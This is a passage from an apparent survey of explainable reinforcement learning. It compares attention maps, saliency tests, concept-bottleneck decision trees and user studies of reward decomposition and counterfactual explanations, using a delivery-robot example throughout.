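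   w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

4. It adds up the values of all cells, each multiplied by its weight, to get a_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j. A small network processes this sum and adds the result to the description of cell i.

d is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights for each cell are positive and add up to 1. Several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, operate in parallel, so different heads can pick up different relations. The network can also repeat the round, so that a cell can receive information that another cell gathered in the first round.

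After the last round, the network keeps only the largest value of each feature across all cells. Further layers turn these values into a probability for each action. The attention weights therefore connect cells to other cells, not to the action.

### Keys, boxes and a gem

Zambaldi and colleagues designed a puzzle called Box-World to test the network. In a 12 × 12-pixel room, coloured keys open boxes with locks of the same colour. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem worth 10 points. Each key works only once, and opening a box on a wrong branch ends the level, so the agent must work out which boxes lead to the gem.

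During training, the agent had to open between one and four boxes to reach the gem. The control agent had extra convolutional layers instead of attention. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents on new kinds of levels without further training.

| Levels | With attention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes to open | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes to open | over 88% | 0% |
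| New key-lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

The "new" pairs had appeared in training, but only on wrong branches. An agent that had memorised which colours to avoid would therefore have failed, so the 97% is good evidence that the agent had learned a general relation between keys and locks. One round of attention was enough when wrong branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes needed more rounds.

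The researchers also trained both kinds of agent on seven small StarCraft II tasks. The agent with attention set new records in six of them and beat a grandmaster's score in four.

| Mini-game | With attention | Control | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
| Find and Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
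| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals and Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

According to the paper's text, the agent with attention did at least as well as the control in every mini-game, but the paper's table shows the control ahead in Collect Minerals and Gas. In five of the other six mini-games, the two agents' scores are within 5% of each other. Most of the improvement over earlier agents must therefore come from what the two agents share, such as a better learning algorithm and longer training. When agents trained with two marines had to control five, the best run with attention generalised better, but results varied widely and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

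### What the maps showed

The claim that the agent is interpretable rests on the attention weights in Box-World. Zambaldi and colleagues looked at the weights for each object on the path to the gem. Each key's weight was mostly on the locks it could open in one head, and on the agent's position in another, which may help with navigation.

Keys and locks share a colour, so the first head might only have been matching colours. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours. The attention weights were still high from keys to their locks and from locks to their keys.

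These maps show the agent's options but not how it chooses between them. In the harder levels, a key can open several boxes, and only one of them leads to the gem. A map that links the key to every lock it opens doesn't explain why the agent picked the right one. The researchers also did not change any weights to see whether the agent would act differently. The generalisation tests show that attention helps the agent solve puzzles, but not that people can read its reasons from the weights.

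The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose its network had the following invented weights at the junction.

| Object | Weight |
|---|---|
| Six people in the hall (0.12 each) | 0.72 |
| Hall door | 0.10 |
| Destination | 0.10 |
| Corridor door | 0.08 |

The high total for the people means the network drew heavily on them. It doesn't show whether they attracted or repelled the robot, because the weights are always positive. The direction of their effect comes from the values and the later layers. If each person's value lowered the hall's score by 5, the people would lower it by 0.72 × 5 = 3.6. A robot that hands out leaflets could have the same weights but values that raise the hall's score by 3.6.

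The weights are also relative, because they must add up to 1. If the people left and nothing else changed, the hall door's weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.36. The door would look more than three times as important, although its key would match the robot's query no better than before.

### The dispute over attention

Language researchers have debated these maps in more detail. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced the attention weights in trained text classifiers. For one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but very different weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same output. They also removed words one at a time and compared each removal's effect on the output with the word's attention weight. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44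 across their datasets.

Agreement was much better in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The main networks were recurrent, so each word's representation contained information about its neighbours before the network applied attention. A high weight on "waste" could therefore reflect the words around it.

Attention weights can also become a poor guide to importance when a network applies attention in several layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer network to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to measure its importance. The rank correlation between importance and attention was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third.

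Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. Because the network also carries each element's own description forward, rollout averages each layer's attention weights with a weight of 1 on the element itself, then multiplies the results across layers. Suppose that in the first layer the robot's cell puts all its weight on itself and the hall door's cell puts all its weight on the people. In the second layer, the robot's cell puts all its weight on the door. The second-layer map shows no link between the robot and the people, but rollout gives the people a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the information that reached the robot through the door.

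In the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with importance from 0.29 to 0.71. In a second network, which judged the sentiment of sentences, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13, though importance was measured differently. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it still can't show whether the people attracted or repelled the robot.

Different attention weights can also produce exactly the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is generally true of infinitely many sets of weights when a head has more elements than there are numbers in each value vector. In the simplest case, two people have identical value vectors, and weights of 0.2 and 0.04 have the same effect as 0.12 and 0.12. Box-World appears to meet the paper's condition, with at least 100 cells and value vectors of 64 numbers. The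 weights for each cell could then vary in at least 100 − 64 − 1 = 35 independent directions without affecting the output. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect and showing only the rest, which they call effective attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, defend attention as an explanation. They argue that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights and the other parts have learned to work with them, so replacing the weights by hand breaks this connection. They also argue that an explanation isn't false just because another one is possible.

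To test this, they trained complete networks to copy the original predictions with weights as different as possible. This was possible, but harder than changing the weights for one text at a time. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On hospital records of diabetes, the scores were 0.753 and 0.503. So the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered, although both sets worked equally well on another dataset, about anaemia.

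Wiegreffe and Pinter also found tasks where a network did almost as well with equal weights for all words. The weights are a poor explanation in such cases because the network barely relies on them. How much it relies on them depends partly on training. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), shuffling the weights lowered the score on one task by 14 points for a standard network and by 66 points for a network that had also learned to predict missing words.

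The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights can produce the same predictions, and they caution against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. A plausible explanation isn't enough for the robot's user, who wants to know what determined the robot's choice.

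Later results also suggest that attention can be faithful in one setting and not in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies a network that detects fake speech. The attention weights tracked how much each input contributed to the decision under one test condition (correlation 0.62), but not significantly under another (−0.28). In the second condition, one group of inputs consistently drew attention, yet the network made fewer errors without those inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish causes. The causal world model had a similar problem when attention alone linked the game clock to the number of supply depots.

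### Changing the game to test the map

An attention map is one kind of saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter most. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of the 9 claims based on attention maps did.

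They then tested three explanations using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state directly. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If this were true, moving the tunnel sideways should move the highlight with it. Instead, the highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right.

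In *Amidar*, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers reset the score, froze it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps had correctly shown that the agent used the score, but they couldn't show how.

The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. The recorded games seemed to support this for one of the five enemies, which was highlighted more strongly when it was closer (correlation −0.28). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so the pattern in the recordings must have had another cause, such as where on the board the agent and the enemy tended to meet.

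These results count against how people interpret the maps more than against the maps themselves. A map can correctly show which pixels affected one decision even if the agent never learned to aim at tunnels. The experiments tested three other kinds of saliency map, not attention maps, but attention maps are open to the same interpretations and can be tested in the same way.

A proper test has to change what the explanation is about and leave everything else alone. Atrey and colleagues describe two ways a test can fail to do this. A distortion changes the pixels without changing the situation, such as by blurring the people in the robot's camera image. The robot has never seen blurred people, so its reaction may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. A "fat-hand" intervention changes too much. For example, closing the building to visitors would empty the hall, but it could also change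 the noise, the lighting and the corridor.

Engineers who test the robot by removing people from the hall should write down the expected result first. If the robot is avoiding collisions, it should switch to the hall when fewer than three people remain, or when all six step behind a railing. If it still takes the corridor when all six are behind the railing, it is reacting to the sight of people rather than to the danger. An attention map could not separate these two explanations, because the network might put high weights on the people in both cases.

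One can also intervene on the weights, for example by setting those for the people to zero. This tests whether the information passes through that head, but it may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the network was trained to handle. Many common tests are questionable by this standard. For example, *CAMAL* (2026) trains attention to match the outlines of relevant objects, and finds that removing highly weighted pixels then lowers the network's confidence more than in the comparison models. This result is encouraging, but removing pixels distorts the image in a way the network may not have been trained to handle.

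*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can disagree even with suitable interventions. Suppose ten people stand in the hall and an explanation highlights four of them. If only those four stayed, the robot would still take the corridor, so they are sufficient to explain the choice. But if those four left, six would remain and the robot would still take the corridor, so the explanation fails a test of whether removing the highlighted objects changes the decision.

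### Agents with named relations

Designers can avoid part of this problem by making the agent decide on the basis of relations that already have names. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their version successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. All the information has to pass through quantities that a person can read:

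image → objects → relations → action

The first step lists the objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second step applies functions that people have chosen, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to use these relations to choose actions, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which becomes the policy. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Unlike an attention weight, this condition includes a direction and a threshold.

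The trees revealed a fault in agents that play *Pong*, a simple game of table tennis. The agent's tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the program that controls the opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. Saliency maps of ordinary neural agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so those agents had seemed to play sensibly.

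Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents dropped to the level of random play. Some of the drop might have occurred because the agents had never seen a screen without an opponent. A second version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after each shot, which breaks the link between its height and the ball's. The researchers cite both versions as evidence against the maps, which included the opponent but didn't show how heavily the agents depended on it.

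The named relations also made the fault easy to correct. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In *Kangaroo*, a tree showed that the agent stayed on the bottom floor to punch monkeys, which earned more points than rescuing its child. An extra reward for approaching the child fixed this.

Across nine Atari games, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary neural agents, and slightly better in five. The comparison is somewhat uneven because people had removed irrelevant concepts for the SCoBots and added rewards in some games. In the skiing game, SCoBots without this help did worse than random play, as did the ordinary agents.

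The method also had nearly perfect information about the objects, because a program read it from the game's memory. When the researchers removed 5% of the objects from this information and shifted positions by a few pixels, agents still learned about as well in every game except *Kangaroo*. But these agents used a neural network for the last step, so the test doesn't show how well the readable trees work with such errors. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) keeps the same three steps and works towards agents that start from images.

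People still have to choose the relations, as in the older logical methods. Delfosse and colleagues say their relations fall short in mazes, because distances between objects don't describe which paths are open. When they gave the trees only the objects' properties, without relations, performance fell in six of the nine games. The same change affected neural networks in only one game, since they can compute the missing relations internally, in a form people can't read.

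A useful relation for the delivery robot would be the number of people within reach of its path through the hall. If everyone in the hall stood behind the railing, a tree that used this number would route the robot through the hall, but a tree that counted everyone there would not.

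## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

A tree that counts the people within the robot's reach can accurately explain the robot's choice of route, but users also need to be able to use that explanation, and researchers seldom test whether they can. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. The existing studies measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

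### What a study can measure

Suppose one user has watched the delivery robot take the corridor every day for a week and can predict tomorrow's trip without knowing the reason for it. A second user has seen the reward chart and knows that the robot uses more energy to avoid collisions, but can't say what it would do with two people in the hall instead of six, because that depends on the exact risk. A third user likes the chart and trusts the robot, but has misunderstood both. The first user would do best on a test of prediction, the second on a test of the robot's priorities, and the third would give the highest ratings in a satisfaction survey.

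Gyevnar and Towers list measures based on what people do with an explanation. Someone checking an agent might predict its next action, pick its goal from a list, name its next subgoal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. For people who work alongside an agent, researchers can measure the team's score or count how often the partners get in each other's way. Each measure is unsuitable for some explanations. For example, the explanation "cross by the corridor" gives away the answer if people are asked to predict a robot's next move.

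Many studies instead rely on ratings of satisfaction, understanding or trust, which can at least suggest whether people would be willing to adopt a method.

### Reward bars and the agent's priorities

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, reports the earliest large test of reward decomposition. The 124 participants, who had no background in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. Participants first predicted the target, then saw the agent's move with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

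The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. Overall, participants who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't by about 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.012). The advantage for saliency maps was about 0.31 standard deviations and was not significant (p = 0.086).

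Part of this gain may reflect the tutorial, which introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. A quarter of the marks were for basic points, such as that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned that goal had seen the bars. More impressively, eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, found a fault in the agent's values. The agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked an enemy, because its values still reflected its random attacks on friends during training. This weakness of drSARSA hardly showed in Cliffworld. About 50 others who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

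For predictions, however, Anderson and colleagues report no overall advantage for any group. They argue that the situations differed so much that pooling them would cancel out the effects. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

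Later studies of reward bars instead tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested 127 people with agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 with agents playing Pacman. They trained several agents for each game with different reward weights. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it was indifferent.

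Half the groups saw reward bars. Some groups saw random moments of the agent's behaviour, and others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for situations where the choice of action matters most. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to reward bars gave no significant overall gain, though it may help in close cases. With both, 55% of people recognised that the fast driver preferred speed to lane changes, compared with 44% for bars with random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random moments alone.

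These results are less surprising than they look, because participants could almost read the answer off a chart of the agent's values for each reward. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. In Pacman, they also determined each agent's true preferences partly from its Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. The bars did not always help. For a Pacman agent that only slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills, no group identified the preference more than 31% of the time. Guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time.

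### Showing what would have happened

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compared reward bars with COViz, a consequence-based method. COViz shows a video of the car taking its chosen action, with a red rectangle marking where its second-best action would have led over the next seven steps. In one study, 115 people in four groups judged the priorities of three highway agents. In another, 49 people used every type of explanation. Satisfaction in the table is on a seven-point scale.

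| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people | Satisfaction, 115 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

In both studies, participants did significantly better with COViz and reward bars together than with either alone. In the larger study, a randomly chosen participant who saw both would have outscored one who saw only reward bars about three times in four. COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly from each other in either study. The paper states that each was better than guessing. That is true only if participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the earlier highway study, because 42% and 45% would be below chance with just two possible answers.

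The combined group also saw reward bars for the alternative action, which neither explanation showed alone. The reward-bar group saw bars only for the action the agent chose. The delivery robot's collision bar for the corridor is 0, so a user who sees only that route's chart might conclude that collisions play no part in the choice. The hall's chart shows that they do. The improvement may therefore come from comparing two charts and not from adding a video. Testing a group with both charts and no video would have settled this.

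The combination was the most accurate explanation but also the least popular. Of the 49 people who tried all three explanations, 26 ranked it last and 28 ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing".

### For and against contrastive explanations

The usual case for contrastive explanations is that people ask contrastive questions, and that the answers are shorter because they leave out whatever the two options share. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

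Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust and their feeling of understanding. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The agents followed plans written by people, so the results may not apply to agents that learn.

The argument against contrastive explanations is that they take effort to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with decision trees that described how an agent moves through a maze. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. Participants had to memorise Alice's rule, which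 was to go up in the lower half of the maze, down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The remaining 51 predicted the agent's move with both kinds of tree. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10. Accuracy was generally high, so the main measure was response time. The table shows how much faster people responded with the complete tree. These values are calculated from the reported test results and are in standard deviations of the difference in response time between the two kinds of tree.

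| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Time advantage of complete tree | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.28 | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | 0.45 | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | −0.06 | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | 0.61 | 90% | 80% |

Participants were significantly faster with complete trees in the two cases where the contrastive tree was large. They also found small complete trees significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were half the size, but Narayanan and colleagues expect them to compare more favorably when a complete tree is too large to follow.

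This is good evidence against describing a whole policy by its differences from another one, at least when the full description fits on a screen. It applies less to the delivery robot's user, who is already thinking of the hall and doesn't need to memorise anything. The experiment also used randomly generated rules as policies, rather than policies from trained agents. The StarCraft II study of causal explanations doesn't settle the question either, because its participants could ask both "why" and "why not".

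### Confidence without understanding

Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained agents in *Ms. Pacman* to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would give an average accuracy of 25%.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (of 5) |
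|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants gave their understanding almost the same rating with the training video as with the description of the next action, but they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. With the description, their most confident answers were right less often than random guesses would be. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

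The reward forecast is the same kind of explanation as the drone's forecasts of coins and a treasure chest. One goal raised its average to 34.9%. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, so better instructions might raise these figures.

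These results are a reason to be cautious about the ratings that eight strategy-game players gave the causal graphs of Zhang and colleagues. The ratings ranged from 4.00 for predictability to 4.75 for reliability, apparently on a five-point scale.

Ratings can also fail to reflect an improvement in understanding. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams of robots that each follow their own policy and see only their surroundings. Its method draws a diagram showing which tasks come before others and which robots do them. Twenty people correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions with these diagrams and 3.1 with an older method that draws a separate graph for each robot, an effect of 0.96 standard deviations. The participants knew their scores before rating the two methods, yet rated the new diagrams significantly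 higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

In a second study, 21 people used written answers to questions such as when two robots complete a task. The order of some tasks is uncertain, so the new method separates conditions that must hold from those that may hold. This time it scored higher on all seven scales, and its effects on accuracy were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations. They were this large partly because the older method, which came from work on single agents, could not express uncertain conditions, so people who used it lacked information they needed. Neither study had a group without explanations.

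### Finding and repairing faults

An engineer may care more about finding an agent's flaws than about predicting its actions. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to identify which of two *Space Invaders* agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. The explanations were altered game images in which the agent would have acted differently. With them, the share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%, according to the summary in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026).

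*ACTER* (2024) found no such benefit for explanations based on changes to the agent's past actions. Its 60 participants had to work out how an agent could have avoided a failure. One group saw which earlier action to change and what to replace it with, while the other saw only which action to change. The first group was no better at diagnosing or correcting the failure. The result may differ because participants had to reason about longer chains of events than a single game image requires.

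Rachum and colleagues propose repair as the standard test for all explanation methods. In their planned benchmark, a language model acts as the engineer. It receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows, and tries to fix the agent. The faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The method's score is how well the repaired agent performs, and the baseline is a language model with no explanation method.

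This design would test very different methods on the same faults, compare them on one scale, and cost far less than tests with people. The paper presents no results yet. It warns that a method that helps a language model may not help a person, and that in related work on auditing language models, tools that did well on their own often failed to help an automated investigator.

Other proposals from 2026 differ in whether they test explanations on people. *ReShap* (2026) asks participants to work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy, and separately to rate their trust in the original and the readable agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) derives logical rules from an agent's behaviour and calculates measures from the rules alone, such as how much two sets of rules differ. This method can show what agents have learned,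 but not whether a person can follow the rules. *BXRL* (2026), which proposes explaining patterns of behaviour instead of single actions, leaves open whether this benefits users and repeats the call for objective measures.

### How far the results reach

The studies support the claim that reward decomposition helps non-experts recognise an agent's priorities better than only watching the agent does, but they don't show that it helps people predict the agent's actions. Causal explanations improved predictions in StarCraft II, but participants in that study didn't have to identify the agent's priorities. No study has given the same people causal graphs and reward bars for the same task, so the two results cannot be ranked. Amitai and colleagues left causal explanations out of their comparison because these usually need extra information, such as a causal graph.

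Small groups make it hard to interpret results that show no difference. A study with 30 people per group, like the StarCraft II study and the larger COViz study, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. COViz and reward bars could differ by half a standard deviation, and a study of this size would probably miss the difference.

The games were simple, which could bias the results in either direction. At four of the 14 decision points in the strategy game, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. A harder task would leave more to explain, but the charts would also be longer, and people with both explanations were already running out of time with six reward bars and five saliency maps. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers with a few minutes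 of training, while many of these methods are meant for engineers.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. In the Pacman study, the description serves as this baseline, and the reward forecast beat it by only six percentage points. Narayanan and colleagues had no such group, so their results show which kind of tree is quicker to use, but not how much either helps.

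Explanations that show simulated consequences have been tested less than reward bars. Apart from the studies of COViz and the reward forecast, the main evidence is the 82-person survey, which measured what people liked rather than how well they understood the agent. The MeanRESP studies of causal explanations have the same limitation.

Few studies have tested hierarchical explanations, although Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of them focused on interpretability. The clearest test used the cooking game, where announcing subtasks brought no significant gain. Boggess and colleagues' diagrams also describe behaviour as named tasks in order, but the robots did not use those diagrams to choose their actions.

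The evidence for relational explanations consists of researchers' own analyses of attention weights and decision trees. The poor results for saliency maps don't establish whether relational explanations help people understand agents, because those maps did not show attention weights. A test with the delivery robot would be simple. One group would see the rule that counts people within the robot's reach, another would see an attention map, and a third would see only the robot's trips. All three would then predict the robot's route when the crowd stands behind the railing.

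## Which method suits which agent and which question?

The existing user studies don't rank the five families, so a choice between them has to rest on what each one answers and what it requires. If a user asks why the robot took the corridor instead of the hall, a good explanation from each family looks like this:

| Family | Answer |
|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | The corridor costs 2 more in energy, but it gains 3 from avoided collisions and 1 from deliveries that would otherwise fail. |
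| Expected consequences | In the hall, the robot would pass six people and have a 10% chance of a collision. In the corridor, it will meet nobody and complete the delivery. |
| Causal model | The robot meets 0 people in the corridor instead of 6, and meeting fewer people makes a delivery more likely. |
| Hierarchical policy | The robot is turning left because its current subtask is "cross by the corridor". |
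| Relational policy | At least three people are within reach of the robot's path through the hall, so its rule selects the corridor. |

Only the first answer sets the extra energy against the danger. The hierarchical answer explains the left turn, not the choice of route.

| | Reward decomposition | Expected consequences | Causal model | Hierarchical policy | Relational policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
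| What it explains | The trade-off behind a choice | What would follow from each option | How an action leads to an outcome | What a movement is for | Which objects mattered and, with readable rules, how |
| What people must supply | Named reward parts | Named outcomes, and usually a transition model or simulator | Named variables, and a graph or varied data | A list of subtasks | Object detection and, for readable rules, named relations |
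| Must the agent be built for it? | Yes, unless a simulator can replay the agent | No for simulation, yes for belief maps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing cost | A set of learned values for each part | A simulation for each question, or extra forecasts in training | Low with a given graph, high for independence tests on many variables | Training several policies | Comparing all pairs of objects (attention) or detecting objects (rules) |
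| Scope | One decision | One decision and the steps after it | One decision or the overall strategy | All movements within a subtask | One decision (attention map) or the whole policy (rules) |
| Typical failure | No bar for something the reward leaves out | A rare but decisive event is missing | The graph explains the environment, not the agent | Nothing explains the choice of subtask | People mistake a weight for a reason |

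The row on building the agent has changed since 2022, when Milani and colleagues wrote that explanations based on rewards or on the environment generally need extra learning during training, so nobody could produce them for a finished agent. CrystalBox and CausalXRL now can. Explanations still need named concepts, and Zhang and colleagues point out that even when a program discovers concepts by itself, people have to group, prune and align them.

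### How faithful is each kind?

Some explanations consist of quantities that the agent uses to act. The reward bars of a drQ agent add up to the values it compares, the lower policy of a hierarchical agent takes the subgoal as an input, and a readable tree can be the policy itself. An engineer can test such an explanation by changing the quantity and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, setting the collision bar's weight to zero should make the robot enter the hall. If the lower policy receives "cross by the hall" and the robot still drives into the corridor, the subgoal was not controlling its route. Reward bars also need checking against many simulated trips, because errors in two bars can cancel out.

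Causal graphs, copied decision trees and CrystalBox's predictors are surrogates. They can agree with the agent in every ordinary situation and still give the wrong reason, so a useful test needs a situation where two possible reasons would lead to different actions, such as a crowd behind a railing. The test should also check every number in the explanation. *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining safety decisions, separately measures how well its explanations match the agent's action, the policy in control, and the agent's own estimates of risk and reward. Even for the agent with the most accurate safety explanations, the method identified the policy in control only 59.2% of the time, and its risk figures had a normalised error of 33.2%.

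A program can avoid surrogates by querying the policy directly. *STACHE* (2025) searches for the connected region of states around the current one where the agent chooses the same action, and for the smallest change that alters the choice. For the delivery robot, the region would be "three or more people in the hall" and the smallest change would be a drop to two. This account of what the agent does is exact, and anyone can check it by running the policy on those states. However, it doesn't explain why the threshold is three, and the method works only when states are discrete.

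Other explanations show a structure that limits what the agent can compute. An attention layer determines which objects can exchange information, and a list of objects determines what information reaches the policy. Such a structure is good evidence about what the agent did not use. If the list leaves out noise, for example, the agent cannot be reacting to noise directly. But the structure is weak evidence about what the agent did with the information it received. Researchers can test that by changing one object, leaving everything else alone, and comparing the result with a prediction written down beforehand.

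*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler test that researchers often use. They remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. The test can miss a decisive input. Suppose the corridor took twelve steps, so that both routes were worth 4, and the robot had settled on the corridor. Hiding the people from its camera would send it into the hall, where it would still earn 4 on average, although the people had determined its route. The test should therefore record the agent's actions as well as its score.

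### Five situations

A developer debugging a reward function should start with reward decomposition, using drQ or its neural version so that all the parts describe one policy. The chart can reveal a part that dominates when it shouldn't, as the shaping rewards did in Lunar Lander, but it doesn't show how a bar got its value. Milani and colleagues suggest combining the charts with methods that find the training experiences that most influenced each part. If the hall's real collision risk were 2%, such a method could lead the developer to the few unlucky trips that made the robot overestimate it. If the fault lies in something the reward omits, the developer needs a different method. The chart can't show that the robot disturbs six people, but a forecast can if someone has listed "passes a person" as an event.

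When an operator asks about a rejected action, the best explanation shows both options, with a forecast of each event's probability beside reward bars for the two actions. This works only if the model of the rejected action is trustworthy. If the robot has hardly ever entered the hall, its own values better explain why it stayed out, even if they are wrong. For an operator who wants the robot to act differently next time, the most useful explanation is the smallest change that would alter its choice.

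For a finished agent that nobody can retrain, the method depends on the remaining access:

- With a simulator and the reward function, use CrystalBox's approach.
- With only the ability to run the policy on chosen states, use a search like STACHE's if the states are discrete.
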